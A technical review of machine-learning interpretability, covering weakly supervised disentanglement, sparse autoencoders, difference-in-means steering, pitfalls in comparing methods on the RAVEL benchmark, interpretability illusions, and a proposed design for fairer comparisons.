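On RAVEL, the best methods learned from the expected answer to every training swap, whereas PCA and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) built their features from activations alone. Researchers have also tried intermediate forms of supervision, which are easier to collect than full labels. These were often enough to reliably separate the factors in images. They have helped in some cases with language model activations, but methods with full labels usually still perform better.

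The table shows what each form of supervision might look like for cities.

| Supervision | What the learner receives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A few attribute labels | The attributes of a small share of the inputs | The country and language of 100 cities |
| Matched pairs | Two inputs and the name of an attribute they share | Paris and Geneva have the same language |
| Ranked pairs | Two inputs and which of them has more of something | Oslo is farther north than Rome |
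| Unannotated pairs | Two inputs that share some attributes, but not which ones | Paris and Geneva |
| Selection labels | Features learned without labels, and labels for choosing among them | The latent that best predicts "French-speaking" |

In *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement by Pairwise Similarities*, Chen and Batmanghelich (2019) use judgements of the similarity between two inputs in one respect, given either as yes or no or as a number. They report that this substantially improved disentanglement in a variational autoencoder (VAE).

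### How a pair rules out a rotation

A learner can use pairs of observations to distinguish independent factors from certain mixtures of them, which Locatello and colleagues proved is impossible from single observations. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) studied pairs of images in which some factors keep their values and the rest change. The learner receives both images but is not told which factors changed.

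Take two independent Gaussian factors and the 45-degree rotation from the earlier example. Suppose z₁ is 1 in both images of a pair, while z₂ is 0 in one and 2 in the other.

| Code | One image | The other image | Coordinates that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original factors | (1, 0) | (1, 2) | Only the second |
| Rotated factors | (0.71, 0.71) | (−0.71, 2.12) | Both |

A single image is consistent with either code. But a learner that knows only one factor changed between two images can reject the rotated code, because both of its coordinates changed. The learner can reject the bent mixtures in the impossibility theorem the same way, because each of their coordinates depends on every factor.

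The shared factors have to vary from pair to pair. If there are three factors and every pair shares z₁ and z₂, the learner can rotate those two into each other, and both new coordinates will remain constant within each pair. The theorem of Locatello and colleagues requires that, for every factor, there must be some chance that it is the only one held constant within both of two randomly chosen pairs. It also assumes that the factors are independent and continuous, that a smooth, invertible process renders the images, and that the learner knows how many factors change. Under these conditions, unlimited pairs determine every factor, up to the order of the factors and the scale on which each is measured.

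In practice the number of changes is unknown, so the method, a modified β-VAE, estimates it for each pair. For each coordinate of the code, it measures the distance between the encoder's distributions for the two images. If that distance is below the midpoint between the smallest and largest distances, the method treats the coordinate as shared and replaces the two distributions with an average. With distances of 0.1, 0.3, 4.1 and 0.2, the midpoint is 2.1, so only the third coordinate may differ between the images. The decoder has to rebuild both images under this constraint.

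The team trained 6,000 models on image pairs from five data sets and compared them with 9,000 unsupervised models. The models trained on pairs separated the factors clearly better, and they remained competitive even when the team used labels to pick the best unsupervised models. Reconstruction error on the pairs also worked for choosing a model, whereas the 2019 study had found no reliable way to choose one without labels.

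More information about the pairs did not always help. Older methods require as input which factor changed, and this generally improved their results when only that factor had changed. When other factors had changed too, they did worse because they treated those factors as shared.

These pairs were artificial. The researchers set the factors, changed some at random and took the matching images, so the unchanged factors were exactly equal within each pair. They also drew the factors independently, whereas the country and language of real cities are correlated.

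### What each kind of supervision guarantees

*Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) splits disentanglement into two properties. A coordinate is consistent with a factor if the factor stays fixed whenever the coordinate does. It is restricted to a factor if changing only that coordinate changes no other factor. Restrictiveness is close to what RAVEL's Isolation score measures.

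The toy activation h = (c − l, l) from the first section separates the two properties. Later layers add the two coordinates to get the country c and take the language l from the second coordinate.

- The second coordinate is consistent with language, since fixing it fixes the language. But it is not restricted to language, because changing it also changes the country.
- The first coordinate is restricted to country, since changing it leaves the language alone. But it is not consistent with country, because the country also changes with the second coordinate.

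Shu and colleagues prove that labeling a factor, pairing examples that share its value, or ranking examples by it is enough to guarantee consistency for that factor, provided the learned model exactly reproduces the data and the supervision. None of the three guarantees restrictiveness, which requires either pairs in which only that factor changes or information about the other factors as well.

Even a complete set of language labels therefore does not guarantee a feature that changes only language. The RAVEL results are consistent with this, since multi-task DAS, which also trains on the attributes that should stay the same, had much higher Isolation than ordinary DAS.

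Partial guarantees can be combined. If some pairs share country and language, and others share language and time zone, a learner that is consistent with both sets is also consistent with language alone. Consistency for every factor gives full disentanglement, and so does restrictiveness for every factor.

The experiments used generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce images that a second network can't tell from real ones. Models trained on five image data sets mostly had the properties that the theory guarantees. Supervising every factor with pairs or rankings gave consistently high scores on the Mutual Information Gap (MIG).

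Across 864 models trained on one data set, consistency and restrictiveness were strongly correlated, although training had targeted only one of them, for a single factor. The theory does not explain this correlation. Shu and colleagues attribute it to the models' inductive biases and leave the cause open. They think the correlation led other researchers to believe that labels for one factor are enough to isolate it. A different architecture, or the activations of a language model, might not have the same bias.

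### A hundred labelled images

Another low-effort option is to label a small sample. In *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019) trained over 52,000 VAEs on four image data sets, with labels for 100 or 1,000 images. A hundred images made up between 0.01% and 0.5% of the data, depending on the data set.

The study compared two ways of using the labels. The first trained 36 models without labels, scored each on the labelled images and kept the best. The second used 90% of the labels in training, with a penalty whenever a coordinate failed to match its assigned factor, and used the remaining 10% to choose a model.

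A few labels worked well both for choosing models and for training them. MIG and DCI disentanglement, computed from only 100 labelled images, generally ranked models in much the same order as the final tests on 10,000 images. Using the labels in training usually worked better than using them only to choose a model, and this advantage held under most kinds of careless labelling.

| Labels for 100 images | Share of trials in which training on labels beat selection alone |
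|---|---|
| Exact | 70.5% |
| Grouped into at most five values per factor | 64.8% |
| 10% chance that a label is random | 67.5% |
| Only two of the factors labelled | 50.0% |

The last figure rose to 62.6% when two factors were labelled for 1,000 images. Locatello and colleagues advise labelling more factors coarsely rather than fewer factors precisely.

On one data set of toy objects, models that also learned from unlabelled images did better than encoders trained only on the labelled ones. Ideally, SAEs would work the same way, with unlabelled text supplying the structure and a few labels connecting it to named attributes. But the image data sets had only a handful of factors, and in most of the experiments the researchers could label all of them, whereas nobody has a complete list of factors for a language model.

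### Pairs of language model activations

Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025) apply the idea of unannotated pairs to text in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*. They train their sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE) on the difference between the activations of two texts instead of on the activations themselves.

They assume that an activation is linear in its concepts, z = Ac, where c lists the strengths of the concepts and each column of A is one concept's direction. The difference between two activations is then

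δz = A(c′ − c)

and every concept that is the same in both texts cancels out. This gets round part of the crowding that superposition causes. In the earlier example of three arrows at 120 degrees, an activation of (1, 0) could mean strengths of (1, 0, 0) or (2, 1, 1). If the third factor never differs within a pair, a difference of (1, 0) can only mean that the first factor rose by 1.

The SSAE encodes each difference as a list of concept changes and rebuilds the difference from that list. Training minimises the reconstruction error while keeping the average number of changes below a limit. This limit rules out rotations just as an SAE's sparsity penalty does. In practice, training limits the sum of the changes' absolute values instead, because gradient methods cannot optimise a count directly.

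Their theorem states that the SSAE recovers the directions of the varying concepts, up to order and scale, under four main conditions:

- The activation is linear in the concepts.
- The directions of the varying concepts are linearly independent, so there are no more of these concepts than dimensions.
- For any two varying concepts, some pairs change one of them without the other.
- The sizes of the changes vary continuously.

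The concepts may be correlated, and most of them may change in a single pair. Country and language could therefore meet the third condition. Geneva and Zurich are in the same country but have different languages, and Paris and Geneva have the same language but are in different countries. Country and continent could meet it only through the few countries that span two continents, such as Russia, where Moscow is in Europe and Vladivostok is in Asia.

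The other conditions also fit city attributes poorly. A change from France to Japan is a jump between two values, so its size does not vary continuously. If each country has its own direction, every change of country switches one direction off and another on. The changes along these directions always add up to zero, so they fail a further requirement that changes span every direction.

Joshi and colleagues suggest pairing any two texts from a corpus, but then nearly every concept might vary in some pair, and a language model could easily have more concepts than dimensions. Their tests used data sets that already contained contrasting pairs, such as a refusal and a compliant answer. Someone had to know the concept to build such a pair, even if the training algorithm never received the concept's name.

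The method was tested on activations from the last layer of Gemma-2-2B. The table gives the mean correlation coefficient, which is 1 when each concept matches its own coordinate perfectly. The top four data sets contain simple word pairs, and the bottom four contain real text.

| Data set | SSAE | Gemma Scope SAE | Linear probe with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Gender | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
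| Two concepts, both may change | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Two correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Bias in Bios | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.97 |

The result for two correlated concepts is the most encouraging, because ordinary SAEs fail when concepts are correlated. The SSAE beat the labelled probe there, perhaps because a probe for one concept also uses the other. On real text, the probe did better every time. The SSAE closed about 55% of the gap between the Gemma Scope SAE and the probe on TruthfulQA, 36% on Bias in Bios, 20% on sycophancy and 4% on refusal. The gain on refusal is well within the variation between runs, and the SSAE's standard deviation on Bias in Bios was 0.21.

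The researchers also tested steering, which means changing a model's output by adding a vector to its activations. A direction for turning English into French, learned from words about occupations, also worked on words for household objects. Ordinary SAEs did no better than simple baselines on this transfer. An SSAE direction also needed less steering strength than a Gemma Scope direction to make Gemma produce female pronouns, but the researchers used gender labels to find it among the directions the SSAE had learned. They did not run RAVEL's swaps, so it is not known whether an SSAE can change a city's country without changing its language.

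*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) moves closer to full supervision by training SAEs with an additional loss that ties latents to known concepts. Each concept is a word in a grammatical role, such as "actor" as the subject. These SAEs reconstructed activations well, and their latents scored highly on feature quality, the probability that a latent is more active on an example with its concept than on one without it. An SAE can therefore represent named concepts when it is trained to, but researchers must list the concepts first.

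### Choosing latents with few labels

A simpler way to use scarce labels is to select a latent from a published SAE, since the latents have already been learned. Suppose an SAE has 16,384 latents, one of which fires exactly when a city is French-speaking, while each of the others fires on a random half of the cities. With 10 labelled cities, about 16 of the wrong latents would match every label by chance. With 20, the expected number falls to about 0.02, so the right latent would almost certainly be the only one that matches every label.

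A linear probe on 4,096 coordinates can normally fit any labelling of 20 examples perfectly, even a random one, so it has to rely on regularisation to find a direction that generalises. If SAE latents matched human concepts, their advantage over the probe should be greatest when labels are few or unreliable.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this prediction in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 binary classification data sets. They compared probes on SAE latents with ordinary probes on activations when labels were few, classes were very uneven, some labels were wrong, or the test data differed from the training data. SAE probes did better on some data sets. To see whether a researcher could benefit from this, the team used validation data to choose the best probe for each data set, once from ordinary methods only and once with SAE probes included. Adding the SAE probes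 gave no consistent improvement.

This is strong evidence against a general advantage for SAEs, because the comparison used them only where they looked promising. It does not rule out an advantage on a particular task. One likely reason for the result is that few latents are as clean as the one in the example. If absorption stops a latent from firing on some of its cases, more labels will not change that.

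A small labelled set also misses many values of an attribute like country, so it cannot identify the latents for those values. *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for recovering concepts from activations, assumes that data are normally incomplete in this way. A data set for the concept "animals" will not contain every animal, so a good method should recover a subspace or curved surface that also contains the missing ones.

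Selecting latents does not close the gap either, even with plentiful labels. On SAEBench's version of RAVEL, SAEs scored well below a subspace learned from labels, although their latents were chosen using thousands of labelled examples.

### Difference-in-means and AxBench

If labels are available, there is a very cheap way to build a feature from them directly. Difference-in-means (DiffMean) averages the activations of examples that contain a concept, averages those of examples that do not, and subtracts:

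w = mean of positives − mean of negatives

Suppose the two positive examples have activations (4, 5) and (6, 3), and the two negative ones have (1, 1) and (3, −1). The averages are (5, 4) and (2, 0), so their difference, w, is (3, 4). Dividing w by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8).

To detect the concept, we score an activation by its inner product with this direction. The positives score 6.4 and 6.0, and the negatives score 1.4 and 1.0. To steer, we add a multiple of the direction to the activation. For example, adding twice the direction to (1, 1) gives (2.2, 2.6) and raises the score from 1.4 to 3.4.

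*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared DiffMean, SAEs and other methods at two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The 500 concepts for each layer came from descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so every concept had a latent that was supposed to represent it. For each concept, a language model helped generate 144 labelled training examples, half of them positive. Each example cost less than $0.00006, so the labels for one concept cost under a cent.

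The detection test included difficult negatives that use a related word in another sense. For a concept about river banks, a difficult negative might mention a bank that lends money. In the steering test, the model answered ordinary instructions while a method pushed it towards the concept. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it included the concept, followed the instruction and read as fluent text. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single rating of 0 makes the score 0.

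DiffMean was among the best methods for detection. For steering, prompting the model to include the concept worked best, followed by finetuning. SAEs trailed DiffMean on both tests. Among methods that edit activations, only ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, came close to prompting and finetuning. It learns one direction per concept from the labelled examples, using a loss that decreases as the desired responses become more likely.

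Wu and colleagues also used the labels to choose the SAE latent that best distinguished positive training examples from negative ones. This brought SAEs close to the labelled methods in detection but did not improve their steering. SAEs had therefore done worse at detection partly because the latent chosen by its description was the wrong one.

DiffMean's success does not show that it separates attributes. In the earlier toy model, country and language are each +1 or −1 and match in 90% of cities. The average activation is (0.8, 1) for French-speaking cities and (−0.8, −1) for Japanese-speaking ones, so DiffMean's language direction is (1.6, 2). Adding it changes country 80% as much as language. AxBench has no equivalent of RAVEL's Isolation score, so it would not penalise the change in country if the answer stayed fluent and relevant.

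### Choosing latents by their effect

In response to such results, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* that researchers usually choose latents by the texts that activate them, which is the wrong criterion for steering. Some latents mainly detect patterns in the input, others have a recognisable effect on the output, and few do both well. This would explain why choosing latents by their activations on labelled text helped detection but not steering.

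An output score measures whether intervening on a latent makes its associated tokens more likely. After researchers removed latents with low output scores, steering performance improved two- to threefold and became competitive with supervised methods. Much of the gap in AxBench therefore came from how researchers chose the latents, not only from what the SAE had learned.

Computing an output score takes no attribute labels, but it requires running the model with each candidate latent changed. These runs provide causal information that an SAE's training never uses. This information is weaker than the counterfactual labels that DAS uses, because nobody has to specify the correct answer. Filtering latents by output score can also raise the average by leaving out concepts that have no effective latent, whereas a supervised method can learn a direction for any concept with examples.

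The output score also measures only whether a latent promotes its own tokens. A latent that makes "Japan" more likely could pass even if it made "Japanese" more likely too. To choose a latent that changes only the country, a researcher would have to check the answers about language as well, which requires knowing which answers should stay the same.

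## What makes comparisons across levels of supervision misleading?

Huang and colleagues list the supervision for PCA and for their sparse autoencoder (SAE) as "None", but that describes only how each method built its coordinate system. Methods ranked by supervision also differ in feature selection, reconstruction error, training data and how freely each can alter the model's behaviour, so the ranking doesn't isolate the effect of labels.

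### Where labels enter each method

The first six rows of the table describe RAVEL as Huang and colleagues ran it. The last describes SAEBench's version.

| Method | Training text | Learning the featurizer | Choosing features | Choosing layer and size | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | Prompts about training entities | No labels | Attribute labels | Counterfactual labels | Counterfactual labels |
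| SAE | Wikipedia sentences naming training entities | No labels | Attribute labels | Counterfactual labels | Counterfactual labels |
| RLAP | Prompts about training entities | Attribute labels | Same step | Counterfactual labels | Counterfactual labels |
| DBM | Pairs of training entities | Nothing to learn | Counterfactual labels | Counterfactual labels | Counterfactual labels |
| DAS | Pairs of training entities | Counterfactual labels for one attribute | Same step | Counterfactual labels | Counterfactual labels |
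| MDAS | Pairs of training entities | Counterfactual labels for all attributes | Same step | Counterfactual labels | Counterfactual labels |
| SAE in SAEBench | The same text for all eight metrics | No labels | Counterfactual labels | Layer fixed; labels set the size | Counterfactual labels |

The SAE on RAVEL learned its latents without labels, but every other step used the benchmark's annotations. Even the training text depended on a list of entity names, though not on the entities' attribute values.

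The attribute labels used to train RLAP and the counterfactual labels used to train DAS also contain much the same information, because RAVEL derives the expected answer to a swap from its table of attribute values. An experimenter who knows the country and language of 100 cities can form 9,900 ordered pairs of a base and a source city, and the table supplies the right answers for every pair. DAS has the advantage of running the language model after each swap during training and adjusting the feature according to the answer. RLAP also had coarser labels for attributes with a very large number of values, such as numeric ones, because Huang and colleagues trained it to predict only the first token of the value.

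RAVEL and SAEBench both report a Disentangle score for SAEs, but they select latents by different criteria. Suppose one latent predicts a city's country with 95% accuracy but does not affect later layers, while another predicts it with 70% accuracy and strongly affects the answer. RAVEL's classifier would favour the first latent, and SAEBench's binary mask, which is trained on the results of swaps, would favour the second. The original RAVEL score measures whether the latents that predict an attribute also control it, while SAEBench's score measures how well a supervised search can control the attribute with any set of latents in the dictionary. Applying both selection rules to one SAE would show how much of the difference between the scores comes from the choice of rule.

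The choice of layer is another problem. The main text of Huang and colleagues' paper reports the highest test score across all layers, but the appendix gives a fixed layer for each entity type. Choosing the layer by its test score would inflate the results. If all 32 layers were equally good and their scores had independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best score would be about 2 points too high on average. Neighbouring layers probably have similar errors, which would reduce the inflation, but it would still be large compared with the 0.2-point difference between the SAE and RLAP on unseen entities.

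### Training on the scored quantity

MDAS minimises a loss with one term for changing the target attribute and one for preserving the others, which are the two things Disentangle measures. The SAE's loss has neither term, so MDAS has an advantage whether or not its features correspond to units of the model's knowledge.

Huang and colleagues limit this advantage by testing on entities or prompt templates that were not in the training data. The Cause scores of MDAS fall sharply for some attributes when the entities are new.

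| Attribute | Cause, unseen templates | Cause, unseen entities |
|---|---|---|
| Laureate's country of birth | 72.8% | 28.0% |
| Laureate's award year | 27.4% | 4.0% |
| City's country | 70.7% | 65.6% |
| Laureate's gender | 73.0% | 78.0% |

The feature for a laureate's country of birth works much better for people in the training data than for new people, which suggests that MDAS partly memorised the training examples. The information was available for new people too, since a linear probe at the same layer predicted their country of birth with 63% accuracy. The feature for a city's country works only slightly worse for cities outside the training data, which is evidence that MDAS found something general.

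These tests don't remove the advantage entirely. The Entity setting reuses the training templates and the Context setting reuses the training entities, so neither tests new entities with new wording. Isolation also covers only the attributes MDAS was trained to preserve, so a country feature could change a city's population or currency without affecting its score. Leaving one attribute out of the loss but testing it would show whether MDAS isolates country from other attributes in general or only from those in the loss.

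Whether training on the scored quantity is unfair depends on what the comparison is for. Someone who has labels and wants to edit a city's country should train for that. If the goal is to test whether unsupervised decomposition recovers attributes, MDAS is better treated as an estimate of how much separation the model allows than as a competitor.

### Reconstruction error

An SAE loses part of the activation even before a latent is swapped, unlike the rotations that PCA, RLAP and DAS use. A low score may therefore reflect the effect of this loss on the model rather than poorly separated latents.

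One remedy is to keep the part that the SAE failed to reconstruct. If D is the decoder matrix, the edited activation becomes

h_new = h_base + D(z_new − z_base)

In the earlier example, an SAE encodes (2, 0.3) with a single latent of strength 1.8 pointing along (1, 0). If the source input gives this latent a value of 0.8, decoding the swapped value alone produces (0.8, 0). The formula above instead subtracts 1 from the first coordinate and produces (1, 0.3). If the experimenter swaps nothing, the formula returns the original activation, while ordinary decoding returns (1.8, 0).

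This correction keeps the part that the SAE missed, which comes from the base city and so may still contain information about that city's country. Keeping it will tend to raise Isolation but can lower Cause. Reporting the scores with and without the correction would show how much it affects them.

One could also train DAS on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations. If DAS still separated country from language, the reconstructions must have kept the necessary information, and the SAE's lower score would have to come from its latents or from how the experimenter chose them. If DAS also failed, the reconstruction would be the more likely cause.

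### Data, size and tuning

Huang and colleagues reported SAE results for a single dictionary size and tried four strengths of the penalty that selects latents. For DAS and MDAS, they tried four subspace sizes for each attribute. RAVEL has 23 attributes, so this required 92 training runs per method in each test setting.

It is unclear whether this favoured the supervised methods. The SAEs were trained on little text, but all of it mentioned relevant entities. Karvonen and colleagues trained much larger SAEs on far more text, and they advise testing several sparsity levels because many of their metrics depend strongly on sparsity. But trying more SAEs also gives the experimenter more chances to use labels to select a good one. The training requirements differ too, since one trained SAE can be used for every attribute, whereas MDAS has to learn a new subspace for each.

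The methods also differ in how much they can adjust to the labels. When DAS chooses a 128-dimensional subspace of a 4,096-dimensional space, it sets about 508,000 independent numbers. A mask over an SAE with 16,384 latents has only 16,384 entries, and it can only select among directions the SAE has already learned. DAS might therefore score higher because it found better features or because it had more ways to fit the training swaps.

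This problem affects MIB's comparison between SAE latents and neurons less, because Mueller and colleagues selected both with the same kind of mask, and there were many more latents than neurons to select from. Their conclusion that SAE latents are no better than neurons is therefore better supported than any estimate of how much worse SAEs perform than DAS, although reconstruction error affects both comparisons.

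### Can a swap create the effect it measures?

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that a learned subspace can pass a swap test even if the model does not use it. They illustrate this with a small linear network that copies its input x to its output:

hidden activation = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × (first unit) + 2 × (second unit) + 1 × (third unit)

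The third unit carries the input to the output. The first unit also contains the input, but nothing downstream uses that unit. The second unit is always zero, but changing it would change the output. Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. A successful swap should then change the output from 1 to 5.

| What the swap copies | New hidden activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
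| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Reading along (0.71, 0.71, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last direction combines the first two units, neither of which has any effect when swapped alone. The reading along this direction is 0.71 for the base and 3.54 for the source. The swap multiplies the direction by the difference, 2.83, and adds the result, (2, 2, 0), to the base. The first unit carries the information that the input has changed, and the second turns it into a change of output. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion because the swap sends the information along a route that is normally inactive.

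A similar pattern appeared in GPT-2 small, on the earlier task of completing a sentence about Mary and John with the right name. DAS looked for a direction that encodes the order of the two names. The measure was how much a swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name over the other one. A reduction of more than 100% means that the preference reversed on average.

| Part swapped | Reduction in preference | Answers that flipped |
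|---|---|---|
| Whole hidden layer of one feed-forward block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction that DAS found in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, keeping only the part that affects the block's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction that DAS found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, without a part that has little effect by itself | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The third row suggests that the direction in the feed-forward block depends on a component that normally has no effect on the model's output. Such components are easy to find there because the block's output matrix reduces 3,072 hidden values to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden layer don't affect the block's output. DAS found illusory directions even after the researchers replaced the block's weights with random numbers. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect under a similar check.

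Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They apply the check to the third unit of the toy network, which Makelov and colleagues regard as the genuine carrier. Keeping only the part of that direction that affects the output gives (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping with this vector changes the output from 1 to 1.8 rather than to 5, so the check would reject the genuine direction as well. The same calculation gives 2.6 for the supposedly illusory direction, which makes it look better than the genuine one.

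This result depends on leaving the shortened vector at its reduced length, whereas a swap along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to strengthen their case, but in this network it removes the effect. The output depends only on the direction (0, 2, 1), so both candidates reduce to that direction. Swapping along it gives the full output of 5, so the check rejects neither candidate. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, since rotating the hidden layer can make the illusory direction take the role of the genuine one. The toy example shows how the effect could arise, but evidence that it matters has to come from real models.

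Wu and colleagues reproduced the main measurements on GPT-2 but interpreted them differently. They consider a direction that flips 4% of answers a failure to find anything. They also point out that a 50% reduction in the preference for the correct name can be trivial. If that name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025 and the other name has the remaining probability, the preference halves but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure the reduction in preference because several parts of a model may share a signal, in which case three such changes together could flip the answer.

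The two groups also disagree about a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues learned directions for changing one fact into another, training and testing each direction on the same pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction could simply output the source's answer, and that a useful test needs many training examples and different test examples.

RAVEL meets that requirement, and it intervenes on the residual stream, which Makelov and colleagues consider less prone to the illusion. The illusion is therefore unlikely to be the main reason DAS and MDAS lead on cities. The debate is more relevant to studies that search inside feed-forward blocks or test on very few examples.

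### Maps flexible enough to fit anything

DAS can only rotate an activation before swapping coordinates. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, study what happens if the rotation can be any invertible function. They prove that such a function can then match any network to any proposed algorithm for its task, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
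- Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer.
- Some activation at each layer can produce each possible output.
- The steps of the algorithm fit the order of the network's layers.
- The network solves the task.

So much freedom is a problem. Suppose, for example, that the function turns each city's activation into a country coordinate and a coordinate for everything else. Replacing Paris's country coordinate with Tokyo's creates a combination that no real city has. The inverse function can turn that combination into an activation that makes the model answer "Japan". A sufficiently flexible function can do this for every pair of cities, even if the network has no separate representation of country.

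The proof shows only that such a function exists, and Sutter and colleagues describe it as a form of extreme overfitting. They therefore also trained flexible functions and tested them on new examples. On a name-completion task like the one above, the functions achieved nearly perfect accuracy on Pythia models with random, untrained weights. They also worked well on trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters, although these models had failed to learn the task. But with one proposed algorithm for a different task, accuracy stayed near 50%, so in practice the functions could not fit every proposed algorithm.

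Rotations, by contrast, came close to perfect accuracy on the 410-million-parameter Pythia model only after training, as the model learned the task. This supports using linear methods, because their success depended on what the network had learned. But Sutter and colleagues note that earlier studies sometimes obtained above-chance results on random networks with less flexible methods, so DAS also needs to be tested on random networks.

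Searching only for linear features could also miss real ones. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly, though some small networks trained on artificial tasks do. Sutter and colleagues think there is strong evidence that some concepts are encoded non-linearly. The disagreement may partly be about what counts as evidence, since reading a concept non-linearly does not show that the model uses it in that form.

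The MIB shared-task entry that used non-linear functions during training outperformed ordinary DAS. Without a test on an untrained model, it is hard to know how much of the gain comes from better features and how much from the method's greater flexibility.

### Attributes that nobody has listed

Every test in RAVEL begins with an attribute that the experimenter can name. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that this is the wrong setting in which to look for the main benefit of SAEs. They distinguish acting on concepts the researcher already knows, such as detecting whether a text mentions dogs or steering a model to be less sycophantic, from discovering unknown concepts, such as those that make people click on a headline.

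In this argument, a concept can be "unknown" even if the researcher is familiar with it. For example, a researcher may know what surprise is without knowing that it predicts clicks. An SAE can list thousands of candidate concepts, and the researcher can then check which of them predict the outcome. DAS, by contrast, requires someone to choose an attribute and label examples of it first.

Peng and colleagues use this distinction to explain why interest in SAEs continues despite their poor results in large comparisons. After two such comparisons, both of which tested known concepts, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give SAE research lower priority. Peng and colleagues also argue that SAEs can be expected to do poorly at detection because an SAE discards some of the information in the activation, which leaves less for a classifier that uses its latents.

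The objection is sound in that RAVEL gives an SAE no credit for finding a useful attribute that is missing from the list. However, this does not explain why the SAE fails to separate country from language, and such failures can mislead researchers during discovery too. If a latent responds to both French-speaking cities and cities in Africa, a researcher might attribute an outcome to language when location was responsible.

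Methods should also be compared separately on discovery, for example by hiding RAVEL's six city attributes from the teams running them. Each team would receive only activations and city names and could propose 20 attributes. Judges would count how many of the six appeared in each list, and swaps on new cities would test whether the proposed features controlled those attributes. A team that found two of the six would score lower than one that found four, even if all 20 of its proposals were plausible.

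That test measures only rediscovery, since the judges already know the answers. Evidence for an attribute that nobody knows in advance has to come from new predictions. In the headline example, researchers could fix their list of concepts using one set of headlines and then measure how well it predicts clicks on another. They should compare the result with PCA and with a language model that reads the headlines and proposes concepts directly. Peng and colleagues mention that researchers already use language models to propose concepts for other interpretable classifiers, so SAEs are not the only way to obtain a list.

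### A design for a fair comparison

The problems above suggest a comparison in which each method has the same information and the same chance to use it. For cities, it could work as follows:

1. Choose one language model, along with cities and prompts that it answers correctly. Test every method on cities and templates that are both new.
2. Count labels by city instead of by swap. Give each method the six attributes of 25, 100 or 400 cities, and make this budget cover training, feature selection and tuning. Allow unlimited unlabelled text, but give PCA the same text as the SAE.
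3. Use one selection rule for all fixed coordinate systems. A mask trained with the multi-task loss can choose among neurons, principal components, SAE latents and the coordinates of a random rotation. MDAS should learn from the same swaps with the same loss.
4. Choose the layer and feature size on validation cities from within the label budget, and try the same number of settings for each method.
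5. Include an empty feature, full replacement, a random subspace of the same size as each learned feature, and an SAE with a frozen random encoder. Report SAE results with and without the reconstruction error added back.
6. Leave one attribute out of the training loss and measure whether swaps preserve it.
7. Repeat the whole procedure with different random seeds and different labelled cities, and then on a network with the same architecture and random weights.

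Current practice gives too little weight to the number of runs per method. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of s, the difference between two averages of n runs has a standard error of s√(2/n). With three runs per method and a standard deviation of 4.5 points, about what Korznikov and colleagues found for some SAEs, the standard error is 3.7 points, so a difference would have to exceed about 7 points to be distinguishable from variation between runs. Detecting a difference of 3 points would take about 18 runs per method. Fewer could be enough if each pair of runs used the same cities and swaps.

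The untrained network cannot answer the prompts even without a swap, so it needs separate treatment. Each method is best measured by how far it raises the score above that of an empty feature in the same network.

| Method | Gain over empty feature, trained network | Gain over empty feature, untrained network |
|---|---|---|
| MDAS | 24 points | 1 point |
| SAE with mask | 17 points | 0 points |
| SAE with random encoder and mask | 11 points | 0 points |
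| Non-linear map | 30 points | 22 points |

In this example, the SAE gains 17 points, but an SAE with a random encoder gains 11, so at most about 6 points are evidence for what the encoder learned. MDAS leads the SAE by 7 points, and almost none of its gain appears in the untrained network. The non-linear map has the highest score, but it can produce most of its gain in a network that has learned nothing about cities.
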